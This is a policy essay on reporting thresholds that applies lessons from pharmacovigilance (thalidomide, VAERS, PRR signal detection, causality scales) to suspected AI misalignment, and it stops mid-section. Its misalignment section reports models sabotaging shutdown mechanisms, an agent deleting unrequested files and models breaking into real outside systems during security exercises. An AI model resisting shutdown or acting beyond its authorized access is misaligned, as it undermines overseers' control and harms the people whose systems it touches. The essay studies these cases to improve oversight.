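# Reporting on suspicion: what drug safety and aviation reporting suggest for AI behavior that may indicate misalignment

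## What a reporting threshold is and how to set one

Incident reporting means telling a company, regulator or other body about an event that caused harm or could have. Aviation, medicine, nuclear power and the pesticide trade all rely on it. Every system needs a reporting threshold, the conditions under which a report is due, and these thresholds differ widely. Under drug safety rules, a report is due when someone suspects that a medicine did harm, even though the cause has not yet been established. Aviation authorities also collect reports of close calls and malfunctions that hurt nobody.

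Reporting mandates for AI are recent. Wei and Heim (2025) found in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* that, as of July 2025, only China and the European Union had adopted them for general-purpose AI. California and New York have since passed their own laws. Deciding when to report is difficult because developers sometimes see an AI system do something alarming before anyone is harmed, and cannot tell at first why it happened. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert review of the field, describes a wider "evidence dilemma" in which policy based on thin evidence may be useless or harmful, but waiting for better evidence may leave people exposed. A reporting threshold settles this dilemma for the narrow decision of whether to report.

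### Kind of event and degree of certainty

Every threshold combines two choices. One is the kind of event that counts. A rule with a harm trigger requires a report only after someone or something has been harmed. Other rules also cover malfunctions or near misses (events that could have caused harm but did not). A behavior trigger requires a report because of what a system did, whether or not harm followed. Wei and Heim order the possibilities from a hazard, which is a flaw in the system, to a situation in which the flaw comes into contact with the outside world, then a near miss, and finally a harm event. How early in this sequence a rule applies greatly affects the number of reports. In one hospital study that Wei and Heim cite, 82% of the safety incidents that staff reported had harmed nobody, and fewer than 1% had caused major harm.

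The other choice is how sure the reporter must be. Under a suspicion trigger, a report is due once there is reasonable suspicion, before anyone has established cause or fault. A higher threshold requires reasonable belief, and the highest requires an investigation to have established the cause.

A reporting rule can be strict about the kind of event and loose about certainty, or the reverse. England's rule for infectious diseases is fairly strict about the kind of event. UKHSA's *Notifiable diseases and how to report them*, guidance from the UK Health Security Agency, sets out a fixed list of diseases that doctors must report, from acute encephalitis to yellow fever. Under the Health Protection (Notification) Regulations 2010, doctors must report an infection that isn't on the list only if they believe it could cause significant harm to human health. But the rule requires very little certainty.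 The law requires a report of "any suspicion" of a listed disease, and the guidance tells doctors not to wait for laboratory confirmation. A different rule might cover every injury connected with a product, but require a report only after the maker's engineers have traced the injury to the product. That rule would look broad but might yield very few reports.

For some dangers, a reporting threshold that requires harm is met too late or never. Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, point to cases where a developer can see the dangerous event but not its consequences, because any harm would occur outside its systems. Examples are a model giving help with a biological weapon, or a thief copying the model itself. They would drop the requirement of harm where the time to intervene is short, severe and irreversible harm is likely, and nobody can see both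 the danger and its result. Their precedent is the World Health Organization's rule on smallpox, under which a country must report even a single case. Most AI rules nevertheless require harm before an incident must be reported. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) finds that policy documents mostly define an incident by harm that has happened, while broader definitions include events that could have caused harm.

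A threshold must also specify how certain a reporter should be, but the usual words for this have no agreed meaning. *Survey on Reporting of Child Abuse by Pediatricians* (Berthold, Clemens et al., 2022) compared 1,249 pediatricians in Pennsylvania, where the law requires a report on "reasonable suspicion" of abuse, with 1,581 in Germany, where the comparable phrase translates as "weighty evidence" and reporting is voluntary. Asked what probability of abuse the phrase implied, 68.5% of the Americans and 78.2% of the Germans chose 50% or more, though answers varied widely in both groups. Many of the same doctors also said that abuse need only rank between second and fifth on their list of possible explanations, which is inconsistent because an explanation with a probability above 50% must rank first. The German response rate was only 9%, so the exact percentages deserve little weight, but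 the inconsistency is harder to dismiss. It suggests that reporters may wait until abuse is more likely than not even when the law requires only suspicion.

Loosely defining which events must be reported leads to evasion as well as confusion. Some American states exempted encrypted data from their rules on reporting data breaches. Wei and Heim cite research showing that companies in those states did not report breaches even when the thieves had also taken the encryption key. Consumer complaints about data breaches fell by 13.1% in states that closed this gap.

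### Who reports, to whom, and when

A threshold only works alongside rules about who reports, to whom and how quickly. Under the English disease rules, doctors report to the local health protection team. They must telephone within 24 hours if a case is urgent, and they must report every case online within three days. Diagnostic laboratories have a separate duty to report the organisms they find. The agency therefore hears early from a doctor who is unsure and later, in many cases, from a laboratory that has a test result.

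When the reporting period starts matters as much as how long it lasts. If it starts only when the reporter has established the cause, a slow investigation delays the duty to report. If it starts at suspicion, the first report will often be incomplete or wrong, and the rules have to allow for that. For severe AI incidents, Wei and Heim suggest requiring a short notice soon after discovery, followed by amendments as the investigation proceeds.

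Who receives a report affects what people are willing to put in it. A regulator with the power to fine can hold companies to account, but that power discourages people from volunteering their own mistakes. Wei and Heim found that systems which pursue both learning and accountability are rare because the two aims call for opposite designs. They also found that fear of exposure and reprisal is a main reason individuals keep quiet, and that this fear persists even in anonymous systems. Confidentiality and limits on punishment help, but full anonymity may leave an investigator with no way to ask the source questions.

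Consumers also report problems to companies more often than to governments. In a European Commission poll that Wei and Heim cite, 81% of consumers with a faulty product had told the retailer or service provider, 26% the manufacturer and 10% a government agency. A government that relies on reports from the public will miss most of the problems the public knows about, unless companies have a duty to pass them on.

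### Reporting and acting

The threshold for reporting is separate from the threshold for acting. A report is a request for somebody to look into a concern. Acting means withdrawing the drug, grounding the aircraft or shutting down the model, and if the concern turns out to be unfounded, having acted on it does far more harm than having reported it.

Medicine has a formal version of this distinction. In *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980), Pauker and Kassirer derived two threshold probabilities to guide a physician who is unsure whether a patient has a disease. The physician should neither test nor treat if the probability of disease is below the lower threshold, treat without further tests if it is above the higher one, and test to find out more if it is in between. Wynants, van Smeden and colleagues (2019) illustrate the same point in *Three myths about risk thresholds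 for prediction models* with the example of a surgeon, who should want a higher probability of disease before operating than before ordering a scan.

Filing an incident report, like ordering a medical scan, should require less evidence than a recall. Companies that expect outsiders to read a report as an admission of fault will wait for the evidence they would want before a recall.

### Misalignment and its ambiguous signs

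An AI system is misaligned if it pursues aims, or uses methods, that its developers and users did not intend. Scheming is the covert pursuit of misaligned aims. Both terms refer partly to the causes of a system's behavior, but an observer can usually see only the behavior.

Suppose a coding agent, an AI model that writes and runs software with little supervision, deletes files nobody asked it to delete. *Scheming in the wild* (2026), a study of incidents gathered from public sources, uses this case to show how blurred the boundary is between misalignment and other failures. The agent may have been pursuing an objective at odds with the user's, but it may equally have misunderstood the instruction, lost track of it, or mistaken the task for fiction or a puzzle. A bug in the surrounding software could also have caused the deletion.

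An experiment in Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* shows how much a model's compliance with a shutdown can depend on the wording of its instructions. Palisade Research, a group that studies dangerous AI behavior, had reported that some models sabotaged a shutdown mechanism to finish a set of math problems. The DeepMind team built a similar test for the model Gemini 2.5 Pro, in which asking for the next problem would trigger the shutdown, and counted any other next step as a failure to comply. Across 1,000 runs, the model complied 7% of the time. When the team added a warning that a shutdown might come and an instruction to allow it, compliance rose to 84%. When the instructions stated that the shutdown took priority over everything else, compliance reached 100%, and it stayed there even when the model read that it would be wiped and replaced. In a third of the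 failures under the original instructions, the model wrote in its reasoning that the shutdown message might be part of the real challenge.

The team concluded that the test showed a risk of accidents from ambiguous instructions and gave little evidence of a drive for self-preservation. One commenter disagreed, arguing that the model had still worked out that staying on would serve its goal, and that a clear order had merely outweighed that reasoning. Another replied that wanting to finish one particular task is much narrower than a general tendency to resist being switched off. Palisade's own follow-up, with different wording, reduced the resistance but did not eliminate it. Specialists still disagree after thousands of controlled runs, so an engineer looking at a single log on the day of an incident can hardly be expected to settle the question.

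Broader tests do not consistently favor either explanation. *How do environmental factors impact AI behaviour?*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, describes more than 600,000 test runs on 23 models. Researchers switched features of the situation on and off and recorded how often the models took unauthorized actions. About half of the change in behavior came from strategic features, such as a conflict between the model's goals and its operators'. The rest came from features such as clearer instructions. The institute cautions that a different choice of features might have given a different split. Even so, the result makes it hard to attribute every alarming act to confusion, or every one to hidden aims. *Model Incrimination*, a 2026 paper on how to investigate such cases, starts from the premise that behavior alone cannot establish misalignment.

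The explanation for an incident can also change after the first public account. In 2026 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, disclosed that its models had broken into real outside systems during security exercises. It first called these incidents closer to operational failures, largely because the models' written reasoning described the targets as simulated. After further experiments it concluded that the behavior did reflect misalignment, and admitted that it had relied too heavily on what a model said it believed. *Deviant Machines* (Lemieux and Abouzeid, 2026), a criminological study of that year's incidents, separates evidence that an agent acted from evidence about why it acted, and Anthropic revised only its account of why. A duty to report break-ins would therefore have applied from the start, while a duty to report established misalignment would have begun only with the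 second assessment. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026) similarly recommends a "deliberately low" bar for listing odd behavior in developers' reports on their own use of AI, so that warning signs appear alongside confirmed cases.

### The decision rule

How low should the bar be? Decision theory gives an answer once someone has put rough values on the outcomes. Let p be the probability that the suspected problem is real. Let B be the benefit of reporting a real problem, compared with missing it, and let C be the cost of a false report. A report then has an expected value of

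p × B − (1 − p) × C

and staying silent has a value of zero. Reporting is the better choice when p × B is greater than (1 − p) × C, which rearranges to

p > C / (B + C).

This is the reasoning behind Pauker and Kassirer's model, which *The threshold model revisited* describes as finding the probability at which a physician would be indifferent between treating and not treating. Wynants and colleagues apply it to suspected ovarian cancer. They score each outcome by the percentage of patients who die or fall severely ill: 95 for a missed cancer, 15 for a cancer found in time and 5 for needless surgery on a benign tumor. B is therefore 95 − 15 = 80 and C is 5, so the threshold is 5/85, or about 6%.

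With B = 99 and C = 1, the reporting threshold is 1%. A chosen threshold also implies a ratio of B to C. Requiring a 50% probability before reporting means treating a false report as exactly as bad as a missed case. Most of the pediatricians in the survey chose a threshold of at least 50%, and it seems unlikely that many of them would defend that weighting.

The rule needs a probability, and intuition is a poor guide when the problem is rare. Suppose that 1% of an AI system's suspicious episodes are real cases of misalignment. A monitor flags 90% of the real cases (its sensitivity) and 5% of the harmless ones (its false-alarm rate). Out of 10,000 episodes the counts would be:

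| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misalignment | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Harmless | 495 | 9,405 | 9,900 |
| Total | 585 | 9,415 | 10,000 |

Only 90 of the 585 flagged episodes, or about 15%, are real. This calculation applies Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, using whole numbers. A flagged episode is probably a false alarm, but it should still be reported because 15% is far above the 1% threshold. An episode without a flag has about a 0.1% chance of being real, so it doesn't need to be reported.

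The same 15% would not justify drastic action. If pulling the system from service made sense only above 50%, the right response to a flagged episode would be to investigate. If a second test of the same quality also flagged the episode, and its errors were unrelated to the first test's, the probability would rise to about 77%. But two tests that read the same log will often make the same mistakes, so the increase would usually be smaller.

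Wynants and colleagues warn that reliable figures for costs and benefits are rarely available, and that the simple formula assumes accurate probabilities. They recommend working with a range of thresholds, which one can find by asking how many false positives would be tolerable for each true positive. Someone willing to read 99 false reports to find one real case has chosen a threshold of 1%, while a limit of 16 false reports implies a threshold of about 6%.

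B goes mostly to the public, while the engineer or company that files the report may face embarrassment, a lawsuit or a fine. Reporters who weigh only the consequences for themselves will wait for too much evidence before reporting, which is a reason to offer legal protection or make reporting compulsory, whatever the threshold is.

C also rises with the number of reports. The first few false reports take some of their readers' time. Once the readers have more than they can handle, as happened with US drug trials, each further false report delays a true one. Wynants and colleagues describe the same effect in health systems with long waiting lists, where a false positive takes a specialist's time from a patient who needs it. In the example above, the flagged episode stays worth reporting until C reaches 18. Beyond that, the threshold is above 15%, and the same evidence no longer justifies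 a report.

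## Reports of suspected side effects of approved medicines

### Thalidomide and the first reporting schemes

Modern drug safety reporting grew out of the thalidomide disaster. The German company Chemie Grünenthal introduced thalidomide as a sedative in 1957, and doctors also gave it to pregnant women for nausea. *Socio-historical analysis of the social importance of pharmacovigilance* summarizes an early warning unrelated to pregnancy, a short letter from Leslie Florence to the *British Medical Journal*. Florence reported that patients who had taken the drug for eight months to two years had tingling feet and hands, leg cramps and some unsteadiness, and that the symptoms subsided when they stopped taking it. Florence could not prove that the drug was responsible, and titled the letter "Is Thalidomide to Blame?"

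Warnings about birth defects followed about a year later. Widukind Lenz, a pediatrician in Hamburg, went door to door to find out why so many babies had shortened limbs. He went public in November 1961, according to Scientific American's *Medical Sleuthing Identified the Dangers of Thalidomide*, and Grünenthal took the drug off the German market within days. In December William McBride, an Australian obstetrician, reported in a letter in *The Lancet* that one in five women who had taken the drug in early pregnancy had given birth to a severely malformed child, and he asked whether other doctors had seen the same thing. UK sales had stopped two weeks before the letter appeared, according to James Lind Library's *Thalidomide an unanticipated adverse effect*.

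Doctors based the case against thalidomide on timing and counts, before anyone could explain how the drug caused harm. Lenz and Knapp (1962), in *Die Thalidomid-Embryopathie*, found the new malformation in 0.17% of Hamburg newborns, while other malformations had not become more common over the same period. Nobody had tested the drug on pregnant animals before it went on sale. Experiments showing that it harmed animal fetuses came only after the withdrawal, according to *The History of Thalidomide*. When Grünenthal executives went on trial in 1968, prosecutors devoted the first phase to showing that thalidomide had caused the damage, according to Time's *Drugs Thalidomide on Trial*. Researchers identified cereblon, the protein that thalidomide acts on, only in 2010, almost half a century after the withdrawal. *The Thalidomide-Binding Domain of Cereblon Defines the CULT Domain Family*, which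 describes that discovery, puts the number of reported cases at more than 10,000 in over 46 countries.

In 1961 a warning reached other doctors only if somebody thought to write to a journal. Governments then set up permanent channels. The UK's Yellow Card Scheme began in 1964 and collects reports of suspected side effects from health professionals, the drug industry and now also patients and carers, as *Yellow Card Scheme looks to the future at 50th anniversary forum* from the MHRA, the UK medicines regulator, explains. Sir Derrick Dunlop, who chaired the new Committee on Safety of Drugs, announced the scheme in a letter to all UK doctors, which the *Report of an Independent Review of Access to the Yellow Card Scheme* reprints. He asked them to report promptly any untoward condition that might result from drug treatment, and promised that nobody would use the reports for disciplinary purposes.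 The World Health Organization (WHO) started an international program in 1968 so that countries could share their case reports, as CIOMS's *Artificial intelligence in pharmacovigilance* (2025) describes. CIOMS is an international council of medical science organizations, and pharmacovigilance is the monitoring of medicines for harm.

### What makes a report valid

Reporting is voluntary for doctors and patients in the UK and mostly voluntary in the US, but companies that sell medicines have a legal duty to report. Regulators in many countries base that duty on E2D, a guideline from the International Council for Harmonisation (ICH), in which regulators and drug companies agree on technical standards. The European Medicines Agency (EMA) published the revised text as *ICH E2D(R1) Guideline on post-approval safety data* (2025), and it took effect in the European Union in March 2026. Under EMA's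 *EU implementation strategy of ICH E2D(R1) Guideline* (2026), companies had until September 18 to change their procedures. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) published the American version, *E2D(R1) Post-Approval Safety Data* (2026), in March 2026.

The guideline leaves several choices to regional rules. The EU rules are in Module VI of EMA's guidance on good pharmacovigilance practices. The US rules are in a federal regulation, 21 CFR 314.80, *Postmarketing reporting of adverse drug experiences*. Its current text is in eCFR, the government's online code of regulations.

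An adverse event is any harm that occurs after a person takes a medicine, whatever its cause. A suspected adverse reaction is an adverse event that someone has reason to think the medicine caused. If a falling branch hits a man taking a blood pressure drug, that is an adverse event, but few people would suspect the drug unless it had made him dizzy.

Suppose a pharmacist phones a drug company on June 1 to report that a 62-year-old woman who recently started one of its medicines is in the hospital with liver failure. The pharmacist gives no opinion about the cause.

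The company first checks that the report includes an identifiable patient, an identifiable reporter, a suspect medicine and an adverse event. This check does not assess how strong the evidence is that the medicine caused the event. "Identifiable" means only that a particular, real person exists. The patient's age or sex is enough, and the reporter may ask to remain anonymous. A statement that "twenty patients" fell ill does not qualify until the company can connect the event to individual people, and a social media username does not by itself establish that a person is real. If any of the four elements is missing, the company should try to obtain it.

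The pharmacist's call is a spontaneous report because nobody solicited it as part of a study or other organized data collection. Under the ICH guideline, a spontaneous report implies a suspected causal link even when the reporter has not mentioned one. EMA's *Guideline on good pharmacovigilance practices (GVP) Annex I* (2024) explains that such reports convey the suspicions of the people who make them. Suspicion is presumed unless the reporter specifically states that the event was unrelated or that a causal link can be ruled out.

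Because of this presumption, the company's opinion of the cause does not determine whether a report is due. If it did, doubtful cases would tend to go unreported, since a manufacturer has a financial interest in concluding that its product was not at fault. Under the guideline, the company may add its own assessment, clearly labeled as such, but it must keep the reporter's original description of the event.

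The US regulation goes further and does not require suspicion. It covers any adverse event associated with a drug's use, "whether or not considered drug related," including overdoses, withdrawal symptoms and failure of the drug to work. When the event comes from an organized study, both systems require a report only if there is at least a reasonable possibility that the drug caused it. This stricter rule makes sense because study staff record every illness that participants develop, so an entry in their files does not show that anyone suspected the drug.

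Under the US regulation, a company's report is not necessarily an admission that the drug caused the harm, and the company may deny that it did. A company that fails to report can lose its approval to sell the drug.

### Seriousness, expectedness and the 15-day deadline

How fast a valid report must reach the regulator depends on two tests, one of which is whether the adverse event is serious. An event is serious if it results in death, an immediate risk of death, a hospital stay, lasting disability or a birth defect. Doctors may also classify an important event as serious if treatment was needed to prevent one of those outcomes. Examples include convulsions that do not lead to a hospital stay and the development of drug dependency.

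An adverse event is unexpected if the product's label does not list it, or lists only a milder or less specific form. The woman's liver failure is serious because she is in the hospital. If the label mentions only raised liver enzymes, it is also unexpected. Two further rules favor faster reporting in doubtful cases. A company that cannot decide whether an event is expected should treat it as unexpected. A listed reaction also becomes unexpected when the patient dies of it, unless the label warns of deaths.

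The main deadlines for spontaneous reports from within each region are:

| Type of adverse event | United States | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| Serious and unexpected | 15 days | 15 days |
| Serious, already on the label | Periodic report | 15 days |
| Not serious | Periodic report | 90 days |

The US requires expedited reports only for serious cases that are unexpected, while Europe requires them for all serious cases. US periodic reports are due every quarter for the first three years after approval and once a year after that.

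Under the ICH guideline, the 15 days run from "day zero," when anyone working for the company, including a contractor, has enough information to see that the four elements are present. In the example, the report is due by June 16. Passing the case between departments does not extend the deadline. The company cannot wait for a diagnosis before reporting, although it must look for one. US companies must promptly investigate every case they report under the 15-day rule, and must keep a record of their efforts if they learn nothing more. New medical information starts another 15-day period for a follow-up report. If the hospital later found that the woman had viral hepatitis, the company would report that too. Reviewers would then judge how likely it was that the medicine caused her illness.

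Under the rules for approved medicines, a suspicion that the drug was responsible is enough, but with a few exceptions, something harmful must already have happened to a patient. An event counts as life-threatening only if the patient was actually at risk of death, not if a more severe version could have been fatal. If a nurse notices a wrong dose before giving it, the ICH guideline calls for an individual report of this near miss only where regional rules require one.

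### How weak reports become a signal

One report of liver failure proves very little about whether the drug caused it. The patient may have had hepatitis or taken another drug, and the report may not include enough detail to tell. Reports are more useful together, when analysts look for a signal, which is information that suggests a new risk worth investigating. Often the signal is a pattern across many reports.

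A reporting database doesn't include the number of people who took a drug or the cases that nobody reported, so analysts can't use it to calculate how many of the drug's users suffer an event. Instead, they compare reports with other reports. The simplest measure is the proportional reporting ratio (PRR), which is the share of a drug's reports that mention an event divided by the same share for all other drugs.

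Suppose a database holds these reports:

| | Name the event | Name only other events | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug of interest | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |
| All other drugs | 100 | 49,900 | 50,000 |

The event appears in 20 of 1,000 reports for the drug, or 2%, and in 100 of 50,000 reports for all the others, or 0.2%. So

PRR = (20 / 1,000) ÷ (100 / 50,000) = 0.02 ÷ 0.002 = 10.

If the drug had followed the pattern of the others, about 2 of its 1,000 reports would have named the event.

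*Use of proportional reporting ratios (PRRs) for signal generation from spontaneous adverse drug reaction reports* (Evans, Waller and Davis, 2001) proposed the cut-offs that many analysts still use: at least three reports, a PRR of at least 2 and a chi-squared value of at least 4. Chi-squared measures how far the counts depart from what chance would produce, and a value of 4 corresponds roughly to the usual 5% significance test. In the example, the chi-squared value is well over 100, and the drug easily meets all three cut-offs.

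The minimum number of reports guards against flukes. If an event had one report for this drug and one among the 50,000 for the others, the PRR would be 50, on the strength of a single case. The WHO's monitoring center in Uppsala deals with the same problem by comparing the observed number of reports, O, with the expected number, E, and adding a half to each:

(O + 0.5) / (E + 0.5).

For that single report, E is about 0.04, so the plain ratio of O to E is about 25, but the adjusted ratio is less than 3. For the drug with 20 reports, E is about 2.4, and the adjustment reduces the ratio only from 8.5 to 7.2. (These ratios are lower than the PRRs because the center includes the drug's own reports when it calculates E.) The adjustment reduces a ratio much more when it is based on few reports, which is sensible because a few reports may be due to chance.

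A high ratio still doesn't show that the drug caused the event. People take medicines because they are ill, and the illness may have caused it instead. Reports for diabetes drugs, for instance, will often mention complications of diabetes. A PRR of 10 also doesn't mean that users face ten times the risk, because the calculation doesn't include the number of users. And because the ratio depends on reports about other drugs, those reports can hide a signal, which specialists call masking. If people filed 1,000 extra reports of the same event for another product, the PRR in the example would fall from 10 to about 0.9, and the signal would vanish although nothing about the first drug had changed.

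Evans and colleagues applied their cut-offs to 15 newly marketed drugs in the UK and found 481 signals. About 70% were known side effects, 13% probably came from the patients' underlying disease, and the remaining 17% needed further evaluation. The large share of known side effects shows that the method detects real ones. But for every signal that needed further evaluation, analysts had to sort through about five that they could already explain.

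### How much the system catches

The FDA's main database for medicines holds more than 30 million reports, and the WHO's global database holds more than 40 million. Ball and Dal Pan (2022), who both work at the FDA, write in *"Artificial Intelligence" for Pharmacovigilance* that the agency receives nearly two million reports a year from industry and several hundred thousand directly from the public. They also describe rising costs and workloads for a limited supply of safety experts. The totals overstate the number of patients because a doctor, a patient and a company may all report the same case. Companies and regulators therefore have to search for duplicates.

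Most side effects never reach a database. *Under-Reporting of Adverse Drug Reactions* (Hazell and Shakir, 2006) reviewed 37 studies from 12 countries that had compared spontaneous reports with a fuller count of cases. In the median study, 94% of side effects had gone unreported, and the middle half of the studies ranged from 82% to 98%. The median was only somewhat lower, at 85%, in 19 studies of specific serious reactions to specific drugs.

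Later work suggests that underreporting varies widely with the event and the product. Miller, McNeil and colleagues (2020) estimated that the US Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System (VAERS), which accepts reports from anyone, had captured between 13% and 76% of cases of anaphylaxis, a severe allergic reaction, depending on the vaccine. For Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare nerve disorder, it had captured between 12% and 64%. Critics of vaccines sometimes apply a single multiplier for unreported cases to every number in VAERS, but no single multiplier can be right for them all.

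García-Abeijon, Costa and colleagues (2023) reviewed 65 studies of the attitudes associated with health professionals' under-reporting of side effects. The most common, in about 86% of the studies, was the belief that only severe reactions need reporting. Lethargy, which includes putting the task off, was almost as common. Uncertainty about whether the drug was responsible appeared in about a third. So some professionals still hold back until they feel surer of the cause, although the reporting schemes ask only for suspicion.

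Under-reporting doesn't distort the PRR if it affects all drugs and side effects equally. If doctors reported 6% of all side effects of all drugs, the 20 reports in the example would represent about 333 cases, but every other number in the table would have shrunk in the same proportion, so the ratio would still be about 10. Uneven reporting, when doctors report one drug or one event far more readily than another, is a more serious problem. Under-reporting can also hide very rare events, because a 94% loss may leave too few reports for anyone to notice.

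The withdrawal of RotaShield, a vaccine against rotavirus, shows how regulators can reason with incomplete reports. The FDA approved it in August 1998. By early July 1999, VAERS had received 15 reports of intussusception, a dangerous folding of the bowel, in vaccinated infants. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) calculated that, after about 1.5 million doses, 14 to 16 infants would develop the condition within a week of vaccination by coincidence. The number of reports was no higher than that. But the CDC knew that many cases go unreported, and most of the 15 infants had fallen ill within a week of a dose. Early data from two groups of children also suggested that the vaccine raised the risk, but they were inconclusive.

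On July 16, 1999, less than a year after the vaccine was approved, the CDC recommended postponing its use while the agency investigated, and the manufacturer withdrew it in October. Murphy, Gargiullo and colleagues (2001) later confirmed the risk in *Intussusception among Infants Given an Oral Rotavirus Vaccine*, estimating roughly one extra case for every 5,000 to 10,000 vaccinated infants.

Few cases move that quickly. Onakpoya, Heneghan and Aronson (2016) studied 462 medicines that regulators or companies withdrew because of side effects between 1953 and 2013. For 72% of them, the supporting evidence was individual case reports. The median time from the first reported reaction to the first withdrawal was six years. Spontaneous reports clearly reveal dangers that trials miss, particularly rare ones, as Ball and Dal Pan also argue. But an early report doesn't guarantee an early decision,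 and some of the delay is unavoidable because regulators also have to weigh a drug's benefits.

### Publicity and the misuse of raw counts

People report more suspected side effects when a drug is in the news. The ICH guideline calls this stimulated reporting and lists media coverage, lawsuits and official warnings among its causes. Companies must still treat the resulting reports as spontaneous, so these reports enter the databases with all the others.

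The effect can be very large. In 2007 the maker of Eltroxin, a thyroid medicine used in New Zealand, moved production to another factory. The tablets changed in size and color, but the active ingredient stayed the same. New Zealand's monitoring center had received 14 reports about the medicine in the previous 30 years, but it received more than 1,400 in the 18 months after the change, amid heavy media coverage (Faasse, Cundy and Petrie, 2009, *Thyroxine: anatomy of a health scare*). Some patients may have reacted to the new formulation, but a roughly 2,000-fold rise in the yearly rate of reports is hard to explain that way.

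Publicity can also distort the PRR. If a news story led 30 more people to report the event in the earlier example, the ratio would rise from 10 to about 24. Analysts can check whether the reports began before the news did, and whether the early cases are convincing without the later ones. They cannot automatically discard the later reports, because a warning may also prompt doctors to recognize genuine cases they had overlooked.

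Anyone can search VAERS, which has made it easy to misuse. In May 2021 the television host Tucker Carlson told viewers that 3,362 people had apparently died after receiving COVID-19 vaccines, a figure based on VAERS reports. At the time, US health providers had to report any death after a COVID-19 vaccination, whether or not they thought the vaccine caused it. At the ordinary US death rate of about 0.9% a year, about 17,000 of every 100 million people die each week. Many people will therefore die soon after vaccination in any mass campaign, even if the vaccine is harmless. A raw count of reports doesn't distinguish these deaths from any the vaccine caused. It also can't prove that a vaccine is safe, as the RotaShield reports showed.

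VAERS also accepts reports before anyone has verified them. James Laidler, a doctor, tested this by reporting that a flu vaccine had turned him into the Incredible Hulk. The system accepted the report, and a staff member later called him about it. Laidler agreed to have it deleted, but said it would have stayed in the database if he had refused.

On April 13, 2021, in the same spring as Carlson's broadcast, the CDC and FDA recommended a pause in the use of Johnson & Johnson's COVID-19 vaccine because of six VAERS reports. Each described a woman who had developed blood clots in the brain together with low levels of platelets, the blood cells that help form clots. Americans had received more than 6.8 million doses, but this combination was so unusual that even six cases stood out. European regulators had also recently linked a similar vaccine to the same condition. The agencies lifted the pause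 ten days later and added a warning to the vaccine's label.

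## Grading how likely a drug caused the harm

When a report of a suspected side effect arrives, a reviewer can try to judge how likely it is that the drug caused it. Specialists call this structured judgment a causality assessment. Two methods are widely used. The WHO-UMC system, which the WHO's monitoring center in Uppsala developed with national drug safety centers, sorts reports into six categories. The Naranjo scale, a questionnaire from Toronto, turns the answers to ten questions into a score.

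Both methods take account of dechallenge, which means stopping the suspected drug, and rechallenge, which means giving it again. The drug looks more suspect if symptoms fade after dechallenge, but many illnesses clear up by themselves, and doctors often treat the patient or stop other drugs at the same time. Symptoms that return on rechallenge are much stronger evidence, because a coincidence would have to happen twice.

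Rechallenge is rare because it exposes patients again to a drug that may already have injured them. The Uppsala Monitoring Centre's *The use of the WHO-UMC system for standardised case causality assessment* calls it "rarely ethically justified." *Large Language Models for World Health Organization–Uppsala Monitoring Centre Drug–Adverse Event Causality* (Ha, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports a positive rechallenge, meaning the symptoms came back, in only 6,228 of the 1,484,350 cases in the FDA's 2024 data (0.4%).

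### The WHO-UMC system

Four of the six categories form a ladder:

| Category | Timing of the event | Other explanations | Response to stopping the drug |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certain | Plausible | None | Points to the drug |
| Probable | Reasonable | Unlikely | Clinically reasonable |
| Possible | Reasonable | Another cause could also explain it | May be unknown or unclear |
| Unlikely | Makes a link improbable | Another cause is plausible | Not a criterion |

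The other two categories are for reports that a reviewer cannot grade. A report is conditional while someone is still collecting or examining the data needed to judge it. It is unassessable if the information is insufficient or contradictory and nobody can add to it or verify it.

Small differences in wording separate the top two grades. A certain case needs "plausible" timing, which gives a positive reason to blame the drug, while the grade below needs only "reasonable" timing, which means timing that is not unreasonable. A certain case also needs a satisfactory rechallenge, unless the other evidence is already convincing. Even after a positive rechallenge, a case can't be graded certain unless the event is an objective, specific disorder or a recognized drug effect, such as anaphylaxis immediately after a patient takes a drug they had taken before.

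Most reports are graded "possible" or "probable", so the Uppsala Monitoring Centre suggests trying one of those grades first and moving up or down a step if the criteria don't fit. Earlier knowledge of a side effect counts for relatively little, since one purpose of the system is to find unknown side effects.

### The Naranjo scale

*A method for estimating the probability of adverse drug reactions* (Naranjo, Busto and colleagues, 1981) presents a scale designed to be quick enough for ordinary clinical use. The scale assigns points to each answer, with zero for any answer that is unknown or inapplicable.

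Suppose the previous section's 62-year-old woman with liver failure had been taking the medicine for three weeks when she fell ill. The hospital stopped it on June 1, and by early July her liver tests were normal. Doctors ruled out viral hepatitis and found no other drug or disease that could explain the failure. No conclusive earlier report links the medicine to liver failure. Nobody gave it to her again, changed the dose or measured its level in her blood, and she had never taken a similar drug.

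| Question | Yes | No | Her score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Are there previous conclusive reports of this reaction? | +1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2. Did the event appear after the patient took the drug? | +2 | −1 | +2 |
| 3. Did it improve when the patient stopped the drug or received a specific antidote? | +1 | 0 | +1 |
| 4. Did it reappear on rechallenge? | +2 | −1 | 0 |
| 5. Are there other causes that could have produced it on their own? | −1 | +2 | +2 |
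| 6. Did it reappear when the patient took a placebo? | −1 | +1 | 0 |
| 7. Did tests find the drug in body fluids at a toxic concentration? | +1 | 0 | 0 |
| 8. Did it get worse with a higher dose or better with a lower one? | +1 | 0 | 0 |
| 9. Had the patient reacted similarly to the same or a similar drug before? | +1 | 0 | 0 |
| 10. Did objective evidence confirm the event? | +1 | 0 | +1 |

A total of 9 or more means definite, 5 to 8 probable, 1 to 4 possible, and 0 or less doubtful. Her score of 6 makes the case probable. It is also probable under the WHO-UMC system, because the timing is reasonable, the doctors have excluded the likely alternatives, and she recovered after stopping the drug.

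One missing fact can change the result, and the two methods do not always react in the same way:

| Change to her file | Naranjo scale | WHO-UMC system |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6, probable | Probable |
| No record of what happened after she stopped the drug | 5, probable | Possible |
| No hepatitis test | 4, possible | Possible |
| Hepatitis test positive | 3, possible | Possible or unlikely |

If a doctor had given her the drug again and the liver failure had returned, her score would have risen only to 8. A score of 9, which counts as "definite", would also have required a conclusive earlier report, so new reactions are the hardest to grade as definite. A WHO-UMC reviewer would likely also grade the case no higher than "probable", because liver failure has too many causes to be a specific sign of one drug.

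### How far reviewers agree

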